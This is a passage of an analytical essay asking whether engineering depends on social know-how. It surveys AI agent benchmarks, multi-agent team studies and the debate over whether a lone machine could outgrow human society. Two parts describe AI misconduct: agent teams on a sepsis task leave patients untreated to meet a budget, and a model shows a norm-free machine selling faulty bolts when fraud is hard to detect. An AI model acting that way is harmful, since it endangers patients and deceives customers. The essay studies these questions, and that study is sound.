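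The other contributions vary in how hard they are to replace. A goal, for example, need not come from a person. Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* argues that natural processes become technology only when people apply them to human purposes. A beaver's dam is not technology by that definition, but it still holds back water. A machine that needed water at the top of a hill would have a goal, and it could score its pumps by how much water reached the top.

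A non-social machine could also do without a simulator, as Thompson did, if it could run enough physical tests. The biggest gap in the evidence concerns parts and fabrication. Each computer search used products of the electronics industry, and none had to make its own metal. Only natural selection worked without any supplier, and it had billions of years and tested an enormous number of organisms at once.

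The machine on the rocky planet would therefore have to search for materials and tools before it could search for a good pump. Those early searches would be the slowest, because it would have no instruments to detect small improvements from one lump of iron to the next. They would also be riskier than Thompson's search, because a bad batch of molten rock could ruin the machine's only furnace, whereas no arrangement of bits could harm his chip.

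## Tests of AI systems on engineering work

Programmers, like Thompson with his chip, lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. They can change a line of a faulty program and run it again within seconds. Software is also the branch of engineering in which AI systems have done best. These systems now work as agents, taking many steps towards a goal by themselves and using tools such as a code editor. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

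### How long a task an AI agent can finish

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times how long they take, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "50% time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

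METR finds the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is a 40-hour week and $\beta$ is 0.8. The agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours, but 95% of the time only on tasks of about one hour. An engineer who wants to rely on the agent without checking its work will care more about the last figure. METR doesn't report horizons for very high reliability, because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

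In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her guess was much too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the next model, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had so few long tasks.

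METR has since added longer tasks. It published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

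The models do worse when no computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from the same update. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

They also do worse on ordinary office work. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

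The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. For September, he puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. When he compares figures for the same models, the extrapolations are still 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimates the horizons from a different index of AI capabilities. Part may also arise, as he discusses, because employees give AI systems some tasks that nobody could do.

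But METR would expect some gap because its tasks are self-contained, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the existing code. The people it times lack this background too, so METR compares its agents with a new employee or a freelancer rather than someone who has worked on the program for years. An agent could match a very able newcomer and still lack background knowledge, such as why a company's payroll program treats March differently.

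### How much faster the work goes

James Trevelyan, who found that young engineers spent about 60% of their time dealing with other people, doubts that AI has sped up software production much. He estimates the overall productivity gain at around 10% by mid-2025 and perhaps 15% by mid-2026, but cites no source for either figure. He says the gain is small because AI has not changed planning, feedback from users or evaluation by clients.

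The explanation is at least arithmetically sound. If a fraction $f$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If writing code takes 16% of the time and AI makes it five times faster, the whole job goes about 15% faster. In Trevelyan's survey of graduates in all branches of engineering, design, drawing and coding together took 6.5% of their time. A machine that did all three instantly would have made those engineers only 7% faster.

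Some recent measurements are much higher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since both groups had AI, this is the gain from using a better model, not from using AI at all.

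METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

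These results contradict Trevelyan less than they seem to. The people in METR's experiment had one well-defined task and no clients, which is the kind of work he agrees AI does well, and how fast a company's models improve doesn't measure how productive its programmers are. But AI research also involves meetings and planning, so if METR is right about Anthropic, Trevelyan's 15% is probably too low for at least some software companies.

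### Why code may be a special case

Trevelyan gives two reasons why AI systems learned to program so well. The first is that expert programmers have put enormous amounts of their work online, partly out of generosity and partly to impress their peers. He cites estimates of 100 billion lines of code on GitHub, a site for sharing programs, and 20 million questions and answers on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another.

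His second reason is that testing a program on a computer costs almost nothing. An AI company can have a model write a program, run it, and reward the model if the result is correct. It can repeat this millions of times without asking anybody, as DeepMind did with Go.

Trevelyan thinks mechanical engineering lacks both advantages. Most mechanical engineers sign confidentiality agreements and cannot publish their calculations or designs. Even a leaked drawing might mislead a model, since the finished product seldom matches the drawing. And nobody can make and test a million slightly different pumps. He says lawyers have the same difficulty, because an AI system can't draft millions of contracts and see how judges interpret them.

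He has spent years developing small personal air conditioners and says chatbots repeat common mistakes about how air conditioning works. Specialists rely on rules of thumb and software that their companies keep private. Owners can't easily measure how well their machines perform, so misunderstandings and advertising claims survive online, and AI companies train their models on both.

If AI systems program well mainly because programmers shared their work, the systems' know-how comes from an unusually generous community. If the main reason is that code is easy to test, a system without such a community might have learned to program anyway, only more slowly. AI companies train the same models on shared code and on test results, so we can't tell from the models' success which matters more.

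Trevelyan's doubt about mechanical engineering is also stronger for some tasks than for others. A simulator can test a bracket's stiffness almost as cheaply as a computer can run a program. It is much less help with corrosion, or with a supplier who sends the wrong steel. (Trevelyan is a cautious forecaster these days. He once confidently predicted self-driving cars by 2017, though luckily, he says, only in private.)

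### Designs that a simulator can mark

Several research groups have built tests that score an AI system's design by simulating it. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 101 design tasks from nine fields, including robotics, structures and computer chips. One type of task is to design a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Many different controllers would work, so the researchers simulate the design and check whether it meets every requirement, rather than comparing it with a model solution.

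The best of the 12 models tested, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time. The best score on the seven mechanical tasks was 29%. No model passed any of the five tasks on analogue chips, which handle continuously varying signals. The models date from early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers also let four of the models revise their designs on 71 of the tasks, showing them the simulator's results after each attempt. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of these tasks. Ten attempts would probably have helped somewhat even without feedback, since the models often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. But human engineers seldom get a design right on the first attempt, so the score after ten rounds is the fairer one.

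Guo and colleagues classified the failures of three models. Between 55 and 67% came from either gaps in knowledge of the field or breaking a requirement stated in the task. Another 10 to 19% came from applying a textbook solution without adapting it, as Ryle's weak chess player did with his maxims. Arithmetic mistakes made up at most 9%.

*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on building a vehicle, a bridge and a rocket in Besiege, a video game with realistic physics. Each task had three levels of difficulty, and each model made 64 attempts at every level. The model worked entirely from text, taking turns as planner, drafter, reviewer and builder. After each step, a program reported where the parts were or why the step was impossible.

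The best model built a working bridge over the narrowest gap in 47% of its attempts and over the middle one in 16%. Only one model crossed the widest gap, twice in 64 attempts. Some of the designs were sensible or even ingenious. One model used the steel trusses found in real bridges, and another built wheels into its bridge to hold it steady, since wheels in the game brake automatically.

Most failed steps were attempts to put a part where another part already was. The model failed to keep track of a three-dimensional object from a written description, and a model that could see the bridge might avoid many such mistakes. The models also had no chance to watch a bridge collapse and try again, which Xia and colleagues list as a limitation.

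### Three blocks in the shape of a T

Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach at Princeton University tested AI agents on *BuilderBench*, a set of more than 50 tasks in which an agent controls a simulated robot arm and has to stack blocks into a given shape. In *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, they report that agents based on the leading models of March 2026 failed the harder tasks, even though the agents could try more than once and write themselves notes between attempts.

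One task was to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third, making a T. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies 2 cm from the centre of the lower one, exactly above its edge. A cube in that position is on the point of falling off. The solution is to turn the bottom cube by 45°, so that its corners point towards the two sides. Its support then reaches

$$\frac{4\ \text{cm}}{\sqrt 2} \approx 2.8\ \text{cm}$$

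from the centre, and each upper cube is safely balanced with about 8 mm to spare.

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, correctly noted that a half-overlap was barely stable, but it never turned the bottom cube. Instead, it planned to put the first upper cube back more precisely, or to place the second quickly enough for the two to steady each other.

In another task, the agent had to keep two cubes in mid-air, one above the other, with nothing underneath. The solution is to grip both cubes at once and hold them there. The agent guessed there was an invisible support, even though it had already seen cubes come to rest on the ground at that spot.

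Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents fail mainly because they don't explore. At each step they do what seems likeliest to finish the task immediately, and they hardly ever try something just to find out what will happen. The researchers say people would play with the blocks more, though they give no figures for human players. (The people they name as examples are two of themselves.)

An agent that doesn't explore can manage if others have already explored and written down the results. A machine without those records would have to explore for itself. But not exploring is a habit of particular AI systems, which were trained largely to give good answers to questions. A computer program can learn by trying things out, as AlphaGo Zero did.

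### Circuit boards and chips

*EDA Bench* (2026) is a harder test of practical design, because the agent has to produce a complete circuit board from a written description. It has to choose the components, work out how they connect, and lay out the copper tracks in KiCad, a free design program. Quilter's system started with an existing schematic. The 35 tasks in *EDA Bench* range from a simple USB connector board to boards that carry a whole computer.

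The researchers score each board by simulating how it would behave at its connectors, so a board that differs from the original can still get full marks. Harder boards count for up to five times as much as easy ones. All 35 original, human-designed boards scored 100%, and deliberately broken versions scored at most 15%.

The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 4.6%. Without the extra weight for hard boards, its average was 5%, the equivalent of fewer than two perfect boards out of 35. At a lower setting, the same model produced a file for every task that the scoring program could read, but it scored only 2.8%. The boards often had the right connectors with plausible labels, but some pins were connected to nothing or two pins were swapped.

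This is a poor result, given that the agents could search the web and the original designs were public. The researchers also ran six tests without web access, in which no agent produced a usable file and every score was zero. Because they had set up the agents to search for public sources, the researchers warn against concluding that the agents can't design a board without other people's designs to look at. A different set-up might do better without those sources.

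The circuit boards were scored in May 2026, and better models have come out since. If progress on circuit boards had matched the pace METR measured for software, the length of job an agent could finish would have doubled almost twice by December. It may not have, but current models can probably do better than 4.6%.

In July, Deng, Chen and colleagues tested agents on a later stage of chip design (*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, 2026). The agents had to turn a description of what a small processor's logic should do into the detailed geometric layout that a chip factory needs, using the same commercial software as professional designers. The researchers compared three ways of organising an agent and four underlying models.

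Giving the agents written guidance on chip design helped them understand the individual steps but didn't reliably get them through the whole process. Many of the physical design failures came from commands written in a form the design software didn't accept, particularly commands that depend on the software's version or how it was started. Agents that got about equally far differed in efficiency by a factor of up to 141 when the researchers weighed design quality against running time and cost.

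An experienced chip designer knows many such quirks of design software, and may have learned them from a colleague. But the software usually reports an error when it rejects a command, so an AI agent could also learn them by trying different versions of the command. These quirks are a good example of know-how that is much quicker to get from a colleague but doesn't have to come from one.

### Four weeks to build a jet engine

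These tests all end with a file, but in spring 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition in which undergraduates used AI to build a real machine. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* describes how 31 students in seven teams had four weeks to design, make and test a small jet engine. The engine was supposed to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust on ordinary jet fuel and complete five one-minute runs. Many students had never seen the inside of a gas turbine.

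The organisers called it the JARVIS Challenge and asked the teams to treat AI as their main engineering partner. The students had practically unlimited use of the leading language models, through a system that let the organisers see every prompt. They also had MIT's machine shops, professional design software and outside suppliers.

In the first week the teams used AI to summarise textbooks, learn the design software, compare designs and find suppliers. One team had an AI agent manage its project. Another team dropped out. Problems began in the second week, when the students had to draw the parts in detail and order them. They found that the models invented facts, agreed with them too readily, and reasoned poorly about how physical things behave. Some students who got no useful answers early on gave up on AI for good.

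Three teams reached the final stage. A team called Fast and Fractured, which had used AI heavily to compare possible designs, was the only finalist whose small test combustor, the part that burns the fuel, lit on the first attempt. The combustor ran up to full power and then burned steadily on pure jet fuel. Late deliveries delayed the team week after week. It eventually ran a complete engine, but the rotor rubbed against the casing and seized.

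The winning team, 811 Crew, had mostly resisted using AI. Its members included mechanical engineers who were good at building things and aerospace engineers who had taken courses on gas turbines. Their engine started, switched to jet fuel and produced net thrust, though MIT doesn't say how much. One member, Elizabeth Tupaj, said AI was good at finding and organising information "but it can't do design".

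The competition wasn't a controlled experiment, so its result doesn't show that human know-how beat AI. No team had to work without AI, and 811 Crew chose to use little of it because its members knew more. Older students did better in general. MIT's account is also inconsistent about Fast and Fractured's experience. It says nobody on the team had worked on gas turbines before, but one of the professors describes the team that moved fastest, apparently the same one, as experienced. She may have meant that its members were further along in their degrees.

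The teams also relied on professors, who reviewed their progress every week and tried to help without giving away answers. One professor, Zoltan Spakovszky, might ask a team whether they knew what a rabbet fit was, without explaining it. (It is a joint in which a raised edge on one part fits into a recess in another and keeps the two centred.) The students could look up the term in a minute, but knowing to ask about it takes much longer to learn, and here a professor supplied that knowledge.

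Spakovszky said that manufacturing, not design or analysis, limited how fast the teams could go. AI could suggest suppliers but couldn't make them hurry. The students reported that it found companies "we had no rapport with", and that these companies had no interest in the teams' deadline. The suppliers who delivered in time were the ones team members had personal relationships with.

### The engineers Ford needed back

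In June 2026 Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had mistakenly believed it could bring in AI and still make a high-quality product. Stan (2026) reports in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that Ford then added 350 experienced engineers to its staff. Ford also came first among mainstream brands in that year's initial quality ranking by the research company JD Power, for the first time in 16 years.

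The headline is a little misleading. Ford had "rehired, newly hired, or promoted" the 350 engineers, so some had never left and others had never worked there. We therefore can't tell from this number how many engineers Ford had tried to replace with AI. A carmaker's ranking depends on many things, including how its competitors did that year, so the engineers may not deserve all the credit.

Poon said that there was nothing fundamentally wrong with the AI, but that experienced engineers had left before they could pass on what they knew to the systems meant to replace them. By his account, the automated tools' training data lacked the engineers' judgement, so the tools amplified poor inputs instead of catching design flaws.

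From this description, the tools seem to have been quality-checking systems that depended on Ford's own data, rather than general-purpose agents like those METR tests. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could do with the same drawings. It is better evidence about know-how, because a company with a century of records apparently hadn't written down enough to replace the people who had left.

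Poon's account also implies that the tools would have worked if the engineers had stayed long enough to teach them. Collins would probably expect some of the engineers' judgement to be impossible to teach this way. Ford hired people instead, so it did not test either view.

### Four kinds of failure

An AI system may fail at an engineering task because it lacks something that only other people can provide, or for reasons that would defeat a badly designed machine in any society. The failures in these cases were of four kinds:

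| What was missing | Example | Does it bear on whether engineering is social? |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | The judgement of the engineers who left Ford | Yes, if it could come only from people |
| Physical access | A way to make and test a million pumps | No |
| Relationships | Suppliers with a reason to hurry | Yes |
| Sound reasoning | Putting a block where another already stands | No |

Reasoning errors were the most common errors in the tests that ended with a file. An agent that breaks a requirement stated in its instructions already has the information it needs. Some failures are harder to classify. An agent that swaps two pins on a standard connector may never have learned which is which, or it may have known and lost track. Either way, the pin order is in a public document, so the agent didn't need a colleague to tell it.

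According to Spakovszky, lack of physical access held back the jet engine teams more than anything else. It is also Trevelyan's main reason for doubting that AI will soon master mechanical engineering, and he may well be right. But this obstacle is physical rather than social, and a machine with its own workshop could make and test its own parts, however slowly.

Ford's case is the best example of missing know-how, because the company had the tools and the data but still needed the people. However, people originally acquired that know-how by seeing which designs caused problems. A machine might learn it the same way if it followed enough cars for enough years, but Ford could not wait that long.

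The suppliers are the clearest example of missing relationships. A busy supplier must decide whose parts to make first, and has no particular reason to choose a stranger, even one with an excellent drawing. The students could have offered more money, or ordered earlier if they had had more than four weeks, but they didn't need to do either because they had a friend at the machine shop.

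## What a non-social machine could do: the arguments

People get many things from each other that a machine might lack, such as a friend at a machine shop. A language model has no friends, but it was trained on more engineering text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People disagree about whether learning from that text counts as social learning or is a way to do without it.

### What a language model inherits

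In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models belong in the same family as print, markets and bureaucracies, because a large model lets people use information that other people have accumulated. They consider it a mistake to think of these models as intelligent agents.

They also compare a large model to a market price. The price of copper compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a motor manufacturer can act on it without knowing anything about mines. A large model similarly provides an incomplete but usable summary of a huge amount of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. By the same reasoning, an engineer who asks about a leaking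 pump is consulting the people who have written about leaking pumps. Shalizi (2025), one of the group, writes on his website that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

If they are right, the models' success at engineering supports the learning claim, since the models got their know-how from people, as engineers do. It doesn't support the necessity claim, because training on human text was the quickest way to build such a model, and nobody has put comparable effort into doing without it. DeepMind's Go programs show the risk of assuming that human data is necessary because the first successful program used it. The first AlphaGo learned from millions of human moves, but in 2017 AlphaGo Zero surpassed it by learning only from games against itself.

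In practice, inheriting the records weakens the objection. A machine that already has them can use them whether or not it could have managed without them, just as an engineer can still use her training after her teacher dies.

But the text a model inherits has gaps. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate about rare or entirely new ones. A model should therefore be better at diagnosing faults in an ordinary pump than in one that a factory modified in 1987. The text also goes out of date, because a new alloy won't appear in it until somebody tests the alloy and publishes the results.

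That somebody might be a machine, and I think their argument is out of date on this point. They write that "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation", and they credit innovation to agents that can act on the world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals. They grant that an artificial system could do this in principle, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from it. Since then, AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and AI agents routinely run a program, see what fails and try something else. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites other researchers who think AI systems already add new things to culture, from game strategies to scientific results.

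In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right, but a machine doesn't have to be self-motivated to discover something about an alloy.

### A genius in the Stone Age

Suppose a machine has read everything and must now work alone, like the repair robot on the distant probe. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, gives reasons in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) to expect little from a lone intelligence.

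Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Other people's intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys. Grace concludes that a machine only as smart as a human would probably achieve "nearly nothing" without a society's help.

The argument also applies to a machine that is much smarter than any human. Somebody twice as clever as everyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good, because nearly all of her technology comes from other people. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it. If it took three years, that is 300,000 person-years of work, and a machine that did the work of a thousand people would need three centuries.

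Most of those people, however, were building and running the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, not thinking about physics. The example therefore suggests that a lone machine would run out of physical labor long before it ran out of ideas.

Grace also mentions mathematics as an exception. If a problem is too hard for the best mathematician, it may be too hard for humanity, so a machine slightly better than that person could outdo everybody. Mathematics depends on the best individual more than building a jet engine does, which may be one reason AI systems have done so well at mathematics.

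François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had made a similar case in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions, and he pointed to feral children, who grow up without human company and never acquire most human abilities. In his view, civilisation can slowly design something smarter than a single brain, but no single brain can design something smarter than itself, and he expected the same to be true of a single AI.

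Feral children are poor evidence about machines, because a human brain needs certain experiences in its early years and a machine may not. Chollet's point about design is harder to judge. AI probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, as METR estimated, but it works with human colleagues and on computers that others supply, so Chollet could fairly attribute the speed-up to civilisation as a whole.

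### Making everything oneself

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether one small group, or one machine, could outgrow the rest of the world. They later collected the exchange in a book.

Hanson based part of his case on an older essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), in which he accuses futurists of expecting too much self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies that import almost nothing, or refrigerator-sized factories that can make anything. He suspects that this expectation comes from our evolutionary past, when a small tribe could make nearly everything it used. People have since become rich by specialising and trading across the world, but most underestimate how much they depend on that trade.

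By his figures, manufacturing at the time took about 15% of the economy's output, and the physical capital used in it, such as factory equipment, took about 5%. A technology that made the equipment almost free would save most of that 5%. To save the rest, somebody would also have to automate quality control, waste management and recovery from errors.

Hanson doubts that people will choose self-sufficiency, though he never says it is impossible. He argues that an isolated group may get better at making things, but a group that trades also gets better and starts far ahead. In a later passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he adds that the difference between human and primate brains at first only allowed faster innovation and did not directly improve performance, so on his account the benefits of human intelligence took a long time to appear.

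He wrongly expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program that could pass for a human in conversation. Language models can now pass for human, and the same model can also write a program or explain how to size a beam. His economic point has held up better, since AI companies depend on specialised chip-makers and their suppliers all over the world.

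Yudkowsky described a drawback of relying on trade in *Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008), just before Hanson posted extracts from his old essay on the blog in November 2008. A company that buys its chips cannot improve them, so its discoveries speed up only the work it does itself. If a firm makes a fifth of what it uses, by cost, and buys the rest, learning to make its own share for nothing cuts its costs by only 20%. If it makes nine tenths, its costs fall by 90%, and it can put the savings into the next improvement.

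His example is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom. A factory that worked this way would have an "unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts" in its surroundings, because atoms of the same kind are interchangeable. This would also remove much of the need for trust, since atoms can't be counterfeited.

Yudkowsky admits that such factories are very advanced technology that nobody would have at the start. He also admits that, although computers help to design better computers, no company or country has ever turned this into a lasting lead. His argument explains why a self-sufficient machine might pull ahead once it existed, but it does much less to explain how a machine with a few spare parts would become self-sufficient.

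### Speed, memory, shopping and copies

Defenders of the lone machine sometimes argue that it would need little help. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* thinks that a good enough reasoner would need only a tiny amount of data before the precise engineering of matter "just clicks". Another commenter asks whether knowing how is enough, since the machine would still need resources. That is the right question, because reasoning alone can't give the friction coefficient of a particular greasy bolt, and someone who knows exactly how to make steel still needs a furnace.

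Speed would help a machine more with some jobs than with others. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than an engineer could read a handbook in minutes, but a year-long corrosion test would still take a year. Memory would help more generally, because a machine that forgot nothing and never died would avoid the losses between generations that Henrich's model depends on.

The machine could also buy what it lacked, or ask for it. That would be sensible, but a machine that orders bolts is no longer non-social in operation, and it can buy them only if others will sell to it. Grace points out that what people can do depends on what society lets them do, such as hold a job or own property, and that people may not grant AI systems the same rights.

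The most interesting reply is that a machine could copy itself. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Dreams of Autarky*, a later discussion of Hanson's essay, thinks an AI would find copying itself far easier than training people. A thousand copies could divide a job among themselves, and because they would all have the same training, they might avoid the misunderstandings that arise between human specialists. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would coordinate better than people do. There was little evidence when she wrote that in 2022, but researchers have since compared teams of AI agents with single agents.

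### Eight coders and a manager

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to one AI agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the basic team, a manager split each job into eight pieces and gave one to each of eight coders. The coders shared a folder of files but could not message one another.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tried the finished program on 100 more, including 28 patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. If it treats $n$ patients out of 100, the average cost in dollars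 is

$$\frac{4000\,n + 500\,(100-n)}{100} = 500 + 35\,n$$

The budget therefore pays for 14 treatments, half the number of patients with sepsis. The researchers deliberately made the two goals incompatible to see which one the agents would give up.

Teams caught a smaller share of patients' cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models; 35 or 36 points with two other models; and only about 1 and 5 points with the two least capable. But in a second job, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

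To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts. On the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. After they adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the difference was about 4 points.

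The adjustment is only statistical, because nobody randomly assigned teams to test or not. It also explained much less of the gap in the news job. Still, the pattern is plausible, because each coder was told to finish one module and most did just that. Psychologists describe a similar pattern, *diffusion of responsibility*, in bystanders who each leave an emergency to somebody else.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The best remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a document setting out what a safe system required. On the sepsis job, teams with both scored about 32 points higher than ordinary teams. Teams with only the lead scored about 26 points higher, and teams with only the document about 15 points higher.

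So the copies did not automatically divide the labour well, but changing the organisation chart fixed most of the problem. The study used only Claude models, and it is better evidence of which of two goals the teams gave up than of how well they could engineer. A single agent could also have done the whole job, whereas the copies reply concerns jobs too big for one agent.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also cites research on 260 arrangements of agents, in which coordination made the answers less accurate when each step of a task depended on the one before.

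Copies also tend to have the same idea at the same time, a problem human colleagues mostly escape. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs only if at least six agents sent requests to option A and at least two to option B. If all nine chose A, some of the capacity was wasted. Each agent in a group then received a different random number. With one model, this hardly changed the total number of requests for A, which went from 160 out of 216 to 158, but the requests were now mixed within groups, and nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs.

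That is a cheap fix but not a very good one. If every agent had simply chosen A at random three times out of four, the chance of a group getting six or seven requests for A would have been

$$\binom{9}{6}0.75^6\,0.25^3 + \binom{9}{7}0.75^7\,0.25^2 \approx 0.53$$

or about 13 groups in 24. A foreman who pointed at two agents and said "you take B" would have got all 24.

### One agent for each person

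Agents that work for different people have a harder problem. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. In some runs one agent served everybody, while in others each user had their own agent and the agents could usually message each other.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run overnight jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. A single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, and a team achieved 30%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Agents in larger teams were also more likely to do nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

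In the setting closest to engineering, four programmers each wanted a correction added to a shared program before a deadline, but the testing machines could not check all four in time. Teams delivered about 80% of the achievable value, and single agents delivered a little over 90%. When the researchers told the agents which corrections mattered most and had a team lead drop the least important one, teams reached 97%.

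Some failures had more to do with timing than with judgement. When agents shared a food order or a holiday booking, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the other users' requests, but often hadn't received them when it paid. Blocking the payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

These conditions were unfavourable for teams because every task was small enough for one agent to do alone. Copies that shared a single goal would also have less to disagree about, though they could still fail to read their messages. Both studies suggest that a machine made of many copies would need much of what human organisations need, such as a leader and a rule about who decides.

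Whether such a machine would still be non-social depends partly on definition. If each copy counts as an agent, then the copies exchange information and rely on one another's work, and any of them can fail the others. The claim that engineering requires shared know-how and trust then survives, but only in a very weak form, because a machine that can work with copies of itself doesn't need human society.

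### Honest because it pays

A machine that is non-social in motive may still deal with others often. The factory purchasing system, for example, pays its suppliers on time only because doing so gets it better terms. Whether such a machine could participate fully in engineering depends on how far prediction and reputation can replace norms.

They can do a lot of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Farrell and Shalizi describe how macaques exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough shared picture of who would beat whom in a fight. A monkey can use this to decide whether to fight without remembering every past encounter. They also point out that markets and bureaucracies coordinate millions of strangers, though neither has anything that could reasonably count as intentions. (The people in them do, of course, and some of those people have norms.)

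The limits of reputation are easy to see in a small model. Suppose a machine sells bolts. An honest order earns it $v$ and an order of falsely marked bolts earns a larger amount, $c$. After each order, the customer returns with probability $\delta$, unless he has discovered a fraud, in which case he never returns. He discovers each fraud with probability $q$. A seller that is always honest expects to earn $v/(1-\delta)$, and one that always cheats expects $c/(1-\delta(1-q))$. Honesty pays at least as well if

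$$q \ge \frac{(c-v)(1-\delta)}{v\,\delta}$$

If an honest order earns $1,000, a dishonest one earns $5,000, and there is a 95% chance that the customer returns, honesty pays when the customer catches at least 21% of bad orders. A machine with no norms would sell good bolts if it expected the customer to catch 30% of bad orders, and bad bolts if it expected the customer to catch 10%. It would therefore be least reliable about the faults that buyers find hardest to detect, such as a cheaper steel that passes a pull test at room temperature.

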